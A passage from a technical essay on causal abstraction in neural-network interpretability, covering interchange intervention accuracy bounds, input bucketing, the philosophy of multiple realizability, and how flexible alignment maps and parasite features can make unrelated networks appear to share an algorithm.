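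Sampling weakens the average bound further. Asiaee applies Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of n independent tests is within √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) of the true score with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A measured error of 2% is compatible with a true error as high as 6.3%, so the bound for two such networks rises from 4% to 12.6%. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point by this method takes about 18,400 swaps.

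Researchers who know which kinds of input worry them can do better by testing those more often. Asiaee's method draws some swaps from the original distribution and others from those where failures seem likely. It then multiplies each result by the ratio of its original probability to its sampling probability, so the average still estimates the original score. The same kind of reweighting can estimate a score under Q, provided the tests include every kind of swap that Q includes.

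The bound is the worst case that two scores allow, and real networks may do much better. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment for Alpaca with one pair of prices in the instruction and tested it with another pair. The best IIA was 0.94 with the original prices and 0.95 with the new ones. However, the change to the instruction was mild, and the first score alone could not have guaranteed the second.

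### Ordinary runs among the swaps

Users don't perform swaps, so for most purposes we want to know whether two networks agree on ordinary runs. An ordinary run is equivalent to a swap in which the base and source are the same input. Only n of the n² ordered pairs are of this kind, so ordinary runs make up 1 in n of the tests. With 1,000 inputs, a network could in principle be wrong on every ordinary run and still have an IIA of 99.9%.

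The same bound for new distributions applies here with a ratio of n, because each self-pair is n times as likely in ordinary runs as among random pairs. For two networks with 2% error each, the bound is already useless at n = 25.

The extreme case can't arise when many inputs share the same internal states, as in the thirteen-neuron network. A swap then usually recreates the state of some ordinary run, so a wrong ordinary answer shows up in many swaps. In a large network, each input produces its own internal states, so this check is mostly lost.

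Results from Alpaca show that a model's IIA can be much higher than its ordinary accuracy. Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 inputs that the model got wrong, so its accuracy on them was zero, and found a best IIA of 0.71. On inputs it got right, the best IIA was 0.88. They took the 0.71 as a sign that the model uses much the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly misses the right answer when it fails.

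The remedy is cheap. Ordinary accuracy takes only n runs to measure, and researchers can report it next to IIA.

### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction fails

An average also doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for identifying them in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They first discard the inputs that the model gets wrong, so that any remaining failure comes from the proposed abstraction. They then build an interchangeability graph, in which each point is an input and a line joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable of H.

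If lines connect every pair of inputs in a set, the set is a clique, and the abstraction passes every swap within it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest clique in graphs of 1,000 examples. But one failed swap is enough to exclude an input from a clique, and finding the largest clique is computationally hard. Li and colleagues therefore accept a set if at least 98% of its pairs are connected. Their search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding the input that leaves the set most densely connected. They call the resulting set a bucket, remove it, and can then repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket an unseen input belongs to.

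Their simplest test is a logic task. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to compute

o5 = (o1 AND o2) OR o3,

where o1, o2 and o3 each record whether two of the input symbols match or differ. The model was right 99.7% of the time. Li and colleagues deliberately began with an H whose only internal variable was the answer, o5. At one location in the middle of the network, DAS found a direction for o5 with an IIA of about 0.78.

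The graph separated inputs where "o1 AND o2" was false from those where it was true. When it is false, o5 equals o3, so a direction that carries only o3 looks as if it carries the whole answer. If the direction carries exactly o3, and the rest of the network supplies "o1 AND o2" from the base, a swap fails when o3 is false in the source and "o1 AND o2" differs between the two inputs. With o1, o2 and o3 each true half the time, the probability of failure is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. The expected IIA is therefore about 0.81, close to the measured figure.

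When "o1 AND o2" is true, the answer is always "true", whatever o3 is. Swaps within this region also succeed, but only for that reason, since the direction doesn't carry o5 there. Swaps between the two regions often fail. The IIA of 0.78 therefore came from one region where H was right about the direction and another where it was wrong.

Li and colleagues then added "o1 AND o2" to H as a variable and repeated the procedure. An early, partial signal for the new variable split the inputs again, this time according to o1. After two rounds they had recovered the full formula and ruled out (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), which gives the same answers through different steps.

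In a more realistic test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who filled the cup. Under H, the model finds the statement by its position in the list. The model answered over 98% of the questions correctly, but only 24% of the pairs in the graph were connected by lines. The well-explained bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the failures were concentrated in the six between them. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting each position by hand.

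A classifier that used only the statement's position picked out unseen questions on which IIA was 90%. With features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features with only a few active at once, a classifier picked out questions on which IIA was 98%. The unseen questions were of the same kind as those used to find the buckets, so the result doesn't show that the boundary would be in the same place for longer lists or different sentences.

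In the last test, Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to look for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that encode the language spoken in a city but not other facts about it, such as its country and time zone. The IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of the pairs had lines. But one bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities each had an IIA of about 98%. They concluded that the directions separate a few large language groups and don't represent language in general.

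The two 98% scores are weaker evidence than they seem. If both cities are English-speaking, H predicts that swapping the language changes nothing, so a swap that had no effect would pass. The list task provides better evidence because its good bucket contains four different positions, and a successful swap between them has to change the answer. Anyone who uses buckets to show where an abstraction works should check that the variable takes different values within each one.

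The method also needs a task and a candidate H to start from. Li and colleagues tested it mostly on single-variable hypotheses, and they expect large, well-explained buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

If an abstraction works on only some inputs, a different one may work on others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an explanation that passes 70% of its swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They let H use different variables for different inputs.

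GPT-2 small was trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. In the early layers, DAS could locate each number separately, and by layer 11 only the complete sum remained. In between, hypotheses such as "the network has added X and Y but not yet Z" were partly accurate. The model seemed to reach this stage at different layers for different inputs.

A combined model assigns each input to one of several hypotheses, or to a trivial model if none of them fits. The trivial model's only internal variable is the final answer, so it always passes but explains nothing about the steps in between. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both the IIA and what they call strength, the share of inputs that have a nontrivial explanation. Requiring a higher IIA generally lowers the strength.

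The benefit of combining hypotheses was clearest on a second task with 64 possible logical expressions. With a required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, single hypotheses covered at most half the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a required IIA of 80%, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, so coverage no longer distinguished them.

The method scores each hypothesis only on swaps between inputs assigned to it, and it assigns the inputs based on which swaps succeed. This describes the 64 expressions well, but it doesn't supply a rule for assigning a new kind of input. Two networks could also combine the same hypotheses but switch between them at different inputs. A researcher who knew only the list of hypotheses would not know which algorithm either network would use on the next input.

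### Equal scores, different failures

The hierarchical equality task shows that two networks with the same score can fail on different inputs. The plus-sign version of the thirteen-neuron network wrongly outputs "not alike" whenever both pairs mismatch. If we instead add 0.5 to the original network's output before the final ReLU, it fails when both pairs match, because the output is then 0.5, which means "not alike". Its other answers are still right, since one mismatch gives 0.51 and two give −1.48, which ReLU turns into 0.

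| Pairs | Correct answer | Plus-sign network | Network with 0.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | alike | alike | not alike |
| One matches | not alike | not alike | not alike |
| Neither matches | alike | not alike | alike |

Each network is wrong on four of the sixteen inputs. Each also fails on a quarter of the swaps of B1 and a quarter of the swaps of B2, so both have 75% accuracy and 75% IIA with the same H and alignment map. The two networks never fail on the same input or swap, so they disagree on half the inputs and after half the swaps, the most that e1 + e2 allows. If every new input consists of two mismatching pairs, one network is always wrong and the other is always right.

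When there are only two possible answers, two networks that fail on the same swap must give the same answer, so their rate of disagreement is e1 + e2 minus twice the share of swaps on which both fail. If each network has a 2% error rate, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 4% of swaps. When there are more than two possible answers, networks that fail on exactly the same swaps can still disagree. For example, they can give different wrong names for the person who filled the cup.

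Researchers can measure the disagreement directly by running both networks on the same swaps and comparing the results swap by swap. If the networks disagree on 0.1% of swaps, instead of the 4% that the scores allow, then with a ratio of 20 the bound on new swaps falls from 80% to 2%, ignoring sampling error. The same calculation works for ordinary runs, where measuring disagreement requires neither H nor an alignment map.

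## Multiple realizability and inference from one realizer to another

Researchers have to run both networks to compare them swap by swap. They would save a lot of work if they could study one closely and use it to predict another that carries out the same algorithm. Philosophers have argued about this kind of inference since the 1960s, mostly using people, octopuses and Martians as examples. In their terms, a realizer is a system that carries out an algorithm or a physical state that plays a given role. A kind is multiply realizable if things with different inner workings can realize it. The usual example is pain, whose possible realizers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, include brain states in mammals, electronic states in suitably programmed computers and green slime in extraterrestrials.

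### Laws whose exceptions come from the realizers

Hilary Putnam introduced multiple realizability into the philosophy of mind in a 1967 paper, "Psychological Predicates". Some philosophers at the time held that pain is identical to a certain physical state of the brain. Putnam pointed out that this state would have to occur in every animal that feels pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and never in a creature that can't feel it. He allowed that parallel evolution might always produce the same state, but he thought this an ambitious hypothesis.

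Putnam's alternative was functionalism, which defines a mental state by what causes it, what behavior it produces and which other states it leads to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains that Putnam originally modeled this on a Turing machine's table of rules. A typical rule is "in state S13, on input I7, produce output O32 and enter state S3". The table doesn't specify what S13 physically is, just as the three-gate equality circuit doesn't specify what stores B1.

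Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the point to every science above physics. One of his examples is Gresham's law, under which people hoard the intrinsically more valuable of two kinds of money with the same face value and spend the other. People have paid with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed checks. A physical description of all monetary exchanges would be a long list joined by "or", whose items have nothing interesting in common physically. Yet Gresham's law, if true, covers them all. Fodor concluded that economics has its own kinds and laws, even though every monetary exchange is a physical event.

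His account also explains why such laws have exceptions. Suppose the high-level law is "S1 brings about S2", and S1 has the physical realizers P1, P2 and so on. The law holds in a given case if physical laws lead from the realizer of S1 in that case to some realizer of S2. If S1 also has a realizer P′ that doesn't lead to any realizer of S2, P′ produces an exception. The exception breaks no physical law and has a physical explanation, but it can't be explained within the high-level science.

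We could remove the exceptions by treating each realizer as a separate kind. Fodor objects that economics would then need as many kinds of monetary system as there are ways to build one, and would have no general laws left.

The equality networks fit this account. According to the three-gate circuit, two mismatching pairs cause the answer "alike". The −0.99 and −0.1 networks both follow this law on bits. Because their weights differ, the −0.1 network has exceptions as soon as a code reaches 2, while the −0.99 network has none until a code reaches 200. So two realizers can share a law but differ in their exceptions, and the circuit doesn't show where those exceptions lie, which is what someone needs to know to predict behavior on new inputs.

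### Green, grue and jade

A generalization is projectible if observed cases that fit it give us reason to expect that the next case will fit it too. Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), showed that fitting the observed cases is not enough. Something is "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit those emeralds equally well, but they conflict about every emerald not examined before the date. Goodman's explanation for why we project "green" and not "grue" was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions.

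The network N⁺ follows all of N's rules up to input n and then returns something else. Much as with grue, the tests up to n equally support the hypotheses that the tested network computes what N computes and that it computes what N⁺ computes.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, used projectibility to argue against Putnam and Fodor. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose millions of jade samples have all been green, and we then discover that every one was jadeite. Each sample is an instance of "jade is green", but together they are evidence only about jadeite, so we would no longer think that "jade is green" was well confirmed.

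*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block 1996) illustrates what goes wrong if we project over such a mixture. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, with no failures. Each of them also has the property "has arthritis or lupus". If that property were projectible, the same records would confirm that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, which implies that it helps people with lupus, even though nobody in the records has lupus.

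An obvious objection is that any kind can be divided in this way. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but we can still infer the color of some emeralds from the color of others. Kim agrees, because African and other emeralds are alike in the relevant respects. The inference fails only when the things joined by "or" are too different for one to be evidence about the other.

Kim's case against general laws about pain has four premises:

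1. A creature is in pain exactly when it is in a suitable physical state, and regularities about pain hold because of regularities among those physical states.
2. Each instance of pain has the same causal powers as the physical state that realizes it.
3. Scientific kinds group things by their causal powers.
4. The realizers of pain in different types of creature have different causal powers.

It follows that pain in general is not a scientific kind. Kim defends the second premise by saying that anyone who denies it must accept higher-level causal powers that nothing physical accounts for. The fourth premise is his reading of multiple realizability, since Putnam and Fodor themselves insist that the realizers are physically diverse.

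Kim applies the conclusion to the hypothesis that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. If the hypothesis is true of humans, it is true because of how human brains work. Evidence from humans would then give us no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work differently. He would replace the general theory of pain with separate theories for humans, reptiles and Martians, each explained by the physiology of that group.

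Fodor can't easily reply that pain is a proper kind while the list of its realizers is not. By the laws of nature, a creature is in pain if and only if it is in one of the states on the list. Kim asks why the list's lack of unity shouldn't count against pain too.

### What Fodor's and Block's replies leave standing

Fodor answered in a 1997 paper, "Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years". One of his points, which Block discusses, is that jade has a closed list of possible realizers, since only jadeite and nephrite could be jade. The list for pain is open, because a silicon creature could be in pain even if none exists. Block thinks this distinction helps Kim, since it seems even harder to project over an open list than over a closed one.

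Fodor's other point is that general laws plainly exist. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, quotes him as saying that the special sciences provide evidence of reliable large-scale regularities whose underlying mechanisms are typically very different. Fodor admitted that he couldn't explain this, writing, "I don't even know how to think about why."

Loewer distinguishes two readings of Fodor's position. On the metaphysical reading, the special sciences have laws over and above those of physics, which Loewer finds immensely implausible. On the weaker reading, physics fixes all the laws, but the special sciences have their own concepts and their own ways of gathering evidence. A biologist can have good evidence for Mendel's laws without knowing how physics makes them true.

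The lighter reading is enough for practical purposes. Finding the same regularity in many different realizers gives investigators some reason to expect it in another, whether or not they can explain it. But Kim's warning about samples still applies. A thousand pieces each of jadeite and nephrite would be much better evidence about jade than a million pieces of jadeite, which are poor evidence about nephrite.

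Other philosophers doubt the premise that Kim shares with his opponents. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that the evidence for multiple realization in nature is much weaker than Fodor assumed. The premise is easy to establish for neural networks, however, because a few lines of arithmetic are enough to build a second realizer. Geiger and colleagues call artificial systems a unique test bed for ideas about implementation, and cite McGrath and colleagues (2024) on multiple realizability and deep learning.

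In his own, more detailed reply to Kim, Block argues that the realizers of a complex function are unlikely to be completely different from one another. Teacups can think in Walt Disney's films, but a real thinking thing needs more structure than a teacup has. The laws of nature limit the ways of making something that can do a given job, which Block calls the Disney Principle. Evolution, learning and deliberate design also push different systems toward the same solutions, and this principle restricts the routes they can take.

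Block therefore distinguishes properties that come from selection or design, working within these limits, from properties that come from the particular realizer. One property of the first kind is that the chance an animal treats a new stimulus like a familiar one falls off roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. The psychologist Roger Shepard found this pattern in pigeons seeing colors and in people hearing Morse code, and he showed that a good engineer would build it in, so we'd expect to find it in other creatures too.

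Block's example of a property of the realizer is an effect found in pilots in the Second World War. Some who flew in unpressurized planes felt pain that dentists traced to old dental work done without a local anesthetic. This effect is very unlikely to have been useful to our ancestors. A creature whose pain had a different physical basis, and that shared no ancestor with us, probably wouldn't have it.

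Block thinks that whether pain is projectible depends on which property we want to project, and that projectibility comes in degrees. Even jadeite gives us some reason to expect that nephrite will be green, because there are a limited number of ways to make a stone that looks like jade.

Kim's point still holds for the peculiarities of particular realizers, and Block admits that nobody knows how strong the Disney Principle's constraints are. In neural networks, training plays the role of selection by favoring correct answers on the training inputs, so two networks trained on the same task should share those answers. Training does not directly select their answers to new kinds of input. The networks may still agree on those inputs, but only if the task has few solutions or training strongly favors one of them.

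### Comparing by outline or by color

A task with two equally good solutions is easy to construct. Suppose the only objects in the tested domain are a red triangle, a blue square and a green circle. One network codes each object by its outline, with triangle, square and circle as 0, 1 and 2, and passes the codes to the original thirteen-neuron equality network. Another does the same with color, coding red, blue and green as 0, 1 and 2.

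There are 81 inputs in the tested domain. On every one of them, the two networks pass on the same four codes, so all thirteen neurons have the same activations in both. Every interchange intervention on those neurons also has the same result in both, and the three-gate circuit is an exact abstraction of each. The networks come apart only when outline and color do:

| Left pair | Right pair | Outline network | Color network |
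|---|---|---|---|
| red triangle, red triangle | blue square, green circle | not alike | not alike |
| red triangle, blue triangle | green circle, green circle | alike | not alike |
| red triangle, red square | green circle, green circle | not alike | alike |
| red triangle, blue triangle | green circle, red circle | alike | alike |

Only the first row is in the tested domain. In the last row, the networks agree for different reasons, since the outline network finds two matches and the color network finds two mismatches.

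If any of the three outlines can have any of the three colors, there are nine possible objects and 9⁴ = 6,561 inputs. Of these, 6,480 are outside the tested domain, and the two networks disagree on exactly half of them (3,240). We couldn't have inferred from their perfect agreement in testing how often they would agree on the new inputs, where they match only as often as two independent coin tosses would.

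Kim's argument applies directly, with networks that compare outlines in place of jadeite and the color network in place of nephrite. Suppose a laboratory has examined a hundred networks that carry out the equality circuit, all by comparing outlines. All hundred output "alike" for the second row of the table. The laboratory would be wrong to conclude that networks carrying out the circuit output "alike" for that input, because the color network carries it out too and outputs "not alike".

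Other claims carry over from the outline network to the color network. If copying B1 from a particular source reverses the answer in one network, it also reverses the answer in the other, as long as the base and source are in the tested domain. This follows from the circuit being an exact abstraction of both networks, so we don't need induction to predict it. As Block would expect, whether "carries out the equality circuit" is projectible depends on what we try to project.

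Goodman's kind of answer lets us set N⁺ aside, because its rule is as odd as grue. It doesn't settle whether our network uses outline or color, since both are ordinary, well-entrenched properties. A general preference for simple rules doesn't settle this either, and neither does the task, unless somebody has said whether "the same" means the same outline or the same color.

Kim would split the kind and study outline networks and color networks separately. Predictions within each group would then be much safer, at least for these objects. But researchers couldn't find out which group a network belongs to by testing it on the 81 original inputs. They would have to examine the weights that process the objects or try new objects that break the original pairing of outline and color. They might also have to split the groups again, since two outline networks can differ in the way that the −0.99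 and −0.1 networks do. Fodor's complaint would then apply again, because a theory with a separate kind for every network predicts nothing about the next one. Kim accepts that the groups might be too small to be worth studying. He says we are fortunate that individual differences between human brains are modest. Experiments would have to show whether trained networks fall into a few large groups.

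### Carrying out an algorithm and explaining new behavior

Geiger and colleagues accept much of what Kim and Block say about prediction but still hold that different systems can carry out the same algorithm. Their standard for carrying out an algorithm is very permissive, since it allows any reversible translation of the network. With no limits on the translation, almost any network carries out almost any algorithm by this standard. They use it because a suitable translation lets us control the system in the algorithm's terms. That would seem to be enough if we wanted to explain only one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time.

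But we almost always want more than that. We observe a small sample of a system's behavior and want to know what it would do elsewhere, and we may also want to know how it will behave after further training. We usually have only a vague idea of what a task includes. Geiger and colleagues think that, for these purposes, a good explanation has to help us predict, so it matters how the system carries out the algorithm.

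In their example of the child who moves on from faces to arrows, the result of comparing the arrows has to reach whatever internal state plays the role of B2. They call the state or structure that carries a piece of information its vehicle. They expect an algorithm to be a productive guide to new behavior when its vehicles are "native to how the system works". If the vehicles exist only under a translation foreign to the system, new inputs are unlikely to reach them.

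The difference is clear in the alternative circuit for the equality task, which computes its answer directly from all four bits and never uses its left-pair variable. Under the contrived translation that turns it into the three-gate circuit, making it behave as if B1 were 1 requires both setting the unused variable to 1 and replacing the rule for the answer with one that uses only the right pair. No single state holds the result for the right pair. A learner that worked this way could find out that two arrows match but have nowhere to store the result, so it would have to change the rule for the answer.

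Native vehicles also help justify the common practice of searching for variables with linear methods such as rotations. If a simple linear operation can extract information, later parts of the network can probably use it too. Geiger and colleagues consider this justification partial, since networks and brains may also use more complicated arrangements.

The requirement doesn't make two realizers agree, though. The outline and color networks both store B2 in the same two neurons, and the next layer uses those neurons directly, so their vehicles are clearly native. Suppose both networks are given two red triangles and then two black arrows, one pointing up and one pointing down. If the outline network has a different code for each direction, the arrows' codes don't match and it answers "not alike". The color network encodes both arrows as black and answers "alike". Native vehicles make each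 network easier to predict once we know how it encodes its inputs, but these two networks encode the arrows differently.

A related question is what the neurons for B2 represent. For a vehicle to represent a property, Geiger and colleagues, following Harding (2023), require that it carry information about the property, that the system use this information, and that the vehicle be able to misrepresent the property. On the original 81 inputs, the neurons for B2 carry perfect information about both whether the outlines match and whether the colors match, and both networks use this information. Whether the color network is making a mistake about the arrows depends on which property its neurons represent. If they represent sameness in general, the network has misrepresented the arrows as the same. If they represent sameness of color, the network has represented the arrows correctly, and its only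 fault is that it solves a different task from the one we had in mind.

Geiger and colleagues discuss Nicholas Shea's 2007 view that we are justified in saying a system represents something only when the supposed representation plays a pivotal role in how the system generalizes. They find this restriction sensible when the aim is to predict behavior on a broad and perhaps vaguely defined task. Shea also suggests that the vehicles of representation may be sets of points in a network's activation space instead of single neurons, which suits variables stored along rotated directions.

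Shea's condition would stop researchers from claiming, on the basis of the 81 inputs alone, that a network represents sameness of outline. And if they need evidence about generalization before they can say what a network represents, they can't then offer the representation as independent evidence that it will generalize that way.

A network's answers to some new inputs can still help predict its answers to others. If it must compare by either outline or color, its answer to the second row of the table shows which it uses, and that determines its answers to the other 6,479 new inputs. The prediction can fail if there are other possibilities. A third network might compare triangles by outline and everything else by color, and it would give the same answer to that row as the outline network.

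## Whether two models really share an algorithm or only appear to

The claim that two networks carry out the same algorithm is only worth making if it could be false, and philosophers have worried for decades that such claims are trivially true. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that practically any physical object carries out any program. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, all different. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and the other two "B", the rock counts as having run the program. John Searle similarly argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

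David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels ignore causal structure. In his account, a program's state has several components, and a physical system runs the program only if it has a separate part for each component and the parts affect one another as the program specifies. The rock has no such parts. Causal abstraction has similar requirements, which researchers test with interventions, so it seemed safe from arguments like Putnam's.

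Researchers can't safely infer from a shared abstraction that two models share an algorithm if they may use any alignment map they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five conditions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Geiger and colleagues regard this as an even stronger triviality argument than earlier ones.

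### Why an unrestricted alignment map always exists

The theorem assumes the following:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. Sentences qualify, and so do digital images of a given size.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it, without a tie.
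4. The network is big enough. It has a neuron for each variable of H, in a suitable order, and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The thirteen-neuron equality network fails the second condition because its sixteen inputs produce only nine states in the first hidden layer. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the condition with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state.

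The proof works for any network that meets the conditions and solves the equality task, whatever method it uses. We can number each input by reading its four bits in binary, so that 1, 1, 0, 1 is 13 and 0, 1, 1, 1 is 7. The alignment map gives the hidden state for input 13 the coordinates (13, 13, 13) and the hidden state for input 7 the coordinates (7, 7, 7). The first coordinate stands for B1, the second for B2, and the third is background. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can always work out B1 from the first and B2 from the second.

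If we copy B1 from input 7 into a run on input 13, we get (7, 13, 13), which never occurs in an ordinary run, so we can choose which hidden state it translates back into. With B1 = 0 from input 7 and B2 = 0 from input 13, H outputs "alike", so we pick an unused hidden state from which the network also outputs "alike". Of the 16³ = 4,096 combinations of coordinates, 16 occur in ordinary runs, and we assign hidden states to the other 4,080 in the same way. The third condition guarantees that suitable hidden states exist, and there are infinitely many because activations are real numbers. If H has variables in several layers, the proof repeats this step layer by layer.

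The map performs all of H's computation here. It looks up B1 and B2, calculates the answer and finds a hidden state that produces it. The network supplies only its ordinary answers and a set of hidden states to choose from.

If we allow such maps, any two large enough networks that solve a task share every algorithm for it that fits inside them. Knowing that they share one then adds nothing to knowing that both solve the task on the tested domain, and their answers elsewhere could still differ. Making the domain larger doesn't help, because the fifth condition requires the network to be right on all of it, which is what we wanted to predict.

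### Searching for the maps

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. The simplest assigns whole neurons to variables. The next is an orthogonal matrix, loosely called a rotation, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). The most flexible is a RevNet, a neural network built to be reversible.

On the hierarchical equality task, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. Using rotations, they found B1 and B2 much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Researchers use this kind of result to say where a network computes something. But when they replaced the rotations with a ten-layer RevNet, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared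 with about 50% for guessing.

Another of their experiments bears even more directly on whether two models share an algorithm, because the right answer was known in advance. The input is three pairs of objects, and a, b and c record whether each pair matches. The same task has two natural algorithms:

(a AND b) OR (b AND c)  and  b AND (a OR c).

They used interchange intervention training to teach one network the left-hand formula and another the right-hand one. At the layer where they had trained the variables in, rotations scored almost perfectly on each network's own algorithm but only about 0.75 and 0.65 on the other one. RevNets scored almost perfectly on both algorithms in both networks. A researcher using RevNets would have concluded that the two networks share an algorithm, even though they had been trained to use different ones.

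The language models in the study came from Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna". H had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the two names recur. Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet RevNets reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of all four sizes. These untrained models break the theorem's fifth condition, so the problem also occurs in practice in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

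In those tests, the training and test data for the map shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a RevNet still scored perfectly and a rotation scored fairly high. The map for the untrained model had apparently memorized facts about particular names, while the trained model represented the order of the names in a way that carried over to new ones. So a flexible map still has some value if it also works on material that wasn't used to fit it.

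The RevNets also failed on an H that stores only the identity of the first object in the equality task. It stayed near 50%, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for it. A RevNet fitted to 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but when fitted to 1.28 million, it never got above 55% even on those. The map in the proof is an enormous lookup table, too large for a RevNet of this size to hold.

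### Control without prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their permissive standard for what counts as carrying out an algorithm. They think the proof shows how to control the network, because anyone who has the map can set B1 without disturbing B2 and get the output that H predicts. They compare the theorem with Conant and Ashby's 1970 result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. That result also puts no limit on how strange the correspondence may be. Philosophers could demand "natural" parts, or an independent account of what the parts represent, but Geiger and colleagues point out that such demands need a basis other than manipulation and control.

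This position is consistent, but it means we can no longer infer shared behavior from a shared algorithm. If two networks implement H in the minimal sense, someone with the right map for each could steer both as H describes, on inputs the maps cover. Predicting behavior beyond those inputs requires more, which for Geiger and colleagues means vehicles native to each network.

An obvious way to learn more from a shared abstraction is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did during training, as we'd expect if the maps were finding something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't formalize it. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps may learn part of the task themselves.

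Restricting the maps has a drawback too, since a network might store a variable nonlinearly. Csordás and co-authors found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a distance along that direction. A linear map can't separate two symbols that lie along the same line. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, though there is evidence that language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix.

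### The subspace illusion

A linear map can also find a variable in a part of the network that doesn't carry it. Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors called this an interpretability illusion in 2023. A network with three hidden neurons is enough to produce it:

h1 = x,  h2 = 0,  h3 = x,  output = 2·h2 + h3.

The output is always x, and it always comes from h3. Nothing downstream uses h1, and h2 is never active.

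Suppose that in H, a variable V copies x and the output copies V, and a researcher looks for V in the first two neurons. The base input is −1, with hidden state (−1, 0, −1), and the source input is 1, with hidden state (1, 0, 1). The researcher replaces the base's coordinate along the diagonal between h1 and h2 with the source's. This adds 1 to both neurons and gives (0, 1, −1), so the output is 2 − 1 = 1, as H predicts. The same swap works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. But h3, the only neuron that normally carries x to the output, still holds −1. The swap reads x from h1, which has no effect on the output, and writes it to h2, which is otherwise silent.

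Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors replied in 2024. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, summarize their argument: a swap involving directions the later layers ignore isn't inherently wrong, because genuine representations often lie partly along such directions. The small network shows why this is reasonable. A swap along the diagonal between h1 and h3 turns the base state into (1, 0, 1), which is the source state. The swap also changes h1, which the later layers ignore, but we'd hardly call it an illusion. A ban on ignored directions would rule out this swap along with the misleading one.

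The swaps here differ in the states they produce. The network reaches (1, 0, 1) whenever x is 1, but it never reaches (0, 1, −1). Researchers could look for states that never occur in ordinary runs. That check would settle this example, but it may not catch the features that *Parasite Features* describes.

### Reading gender and writing number

The paper begins with a thought experiment about an English language model, N, that makes verbs agree with their subjects. A copy, N′, has one extra neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so N′ behaves exactly like N. The paper then proposes an absurd H, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. H predicts "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are".

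An alignment map can make N′ look as if it contains this rule. When a linear map swaps one coordinate, the new state is

base + ( r · (source − base) ) w,

where r is the direction the swap reads from and w is the direction it writes to. The only restriction on w is that r · w = 1, so the two directions can be quite different.

Suppose we describe a state of N′ by a pair of numbers, the value of the gender neuron and the position along a direction that controls the verb. The verb is plural when this position is above 1 and singular when it is below −1. All the subjects are singular, so their position is −3. Let the map read along r = (1, 0) and write along w = (1, 3). If the base is masculine, at (−1, −3), and the source is feminine, at (1, −3), the source is 2 higher along r. The swap adds 2 × (1, 3) to the base and produces (1, 3), which gives a plural verb. If both subjects have the same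 gender, the swap changes almost nothing.

Sutter and colleagues call the direction that separates the inputs a discriminative direction and the one that controls the output a steering direction. A parasite feature links the two when the model itself doesn't. They prove that a linear map can create the link whenever

gap / spread > (reach + threshold) / (2 × margin).

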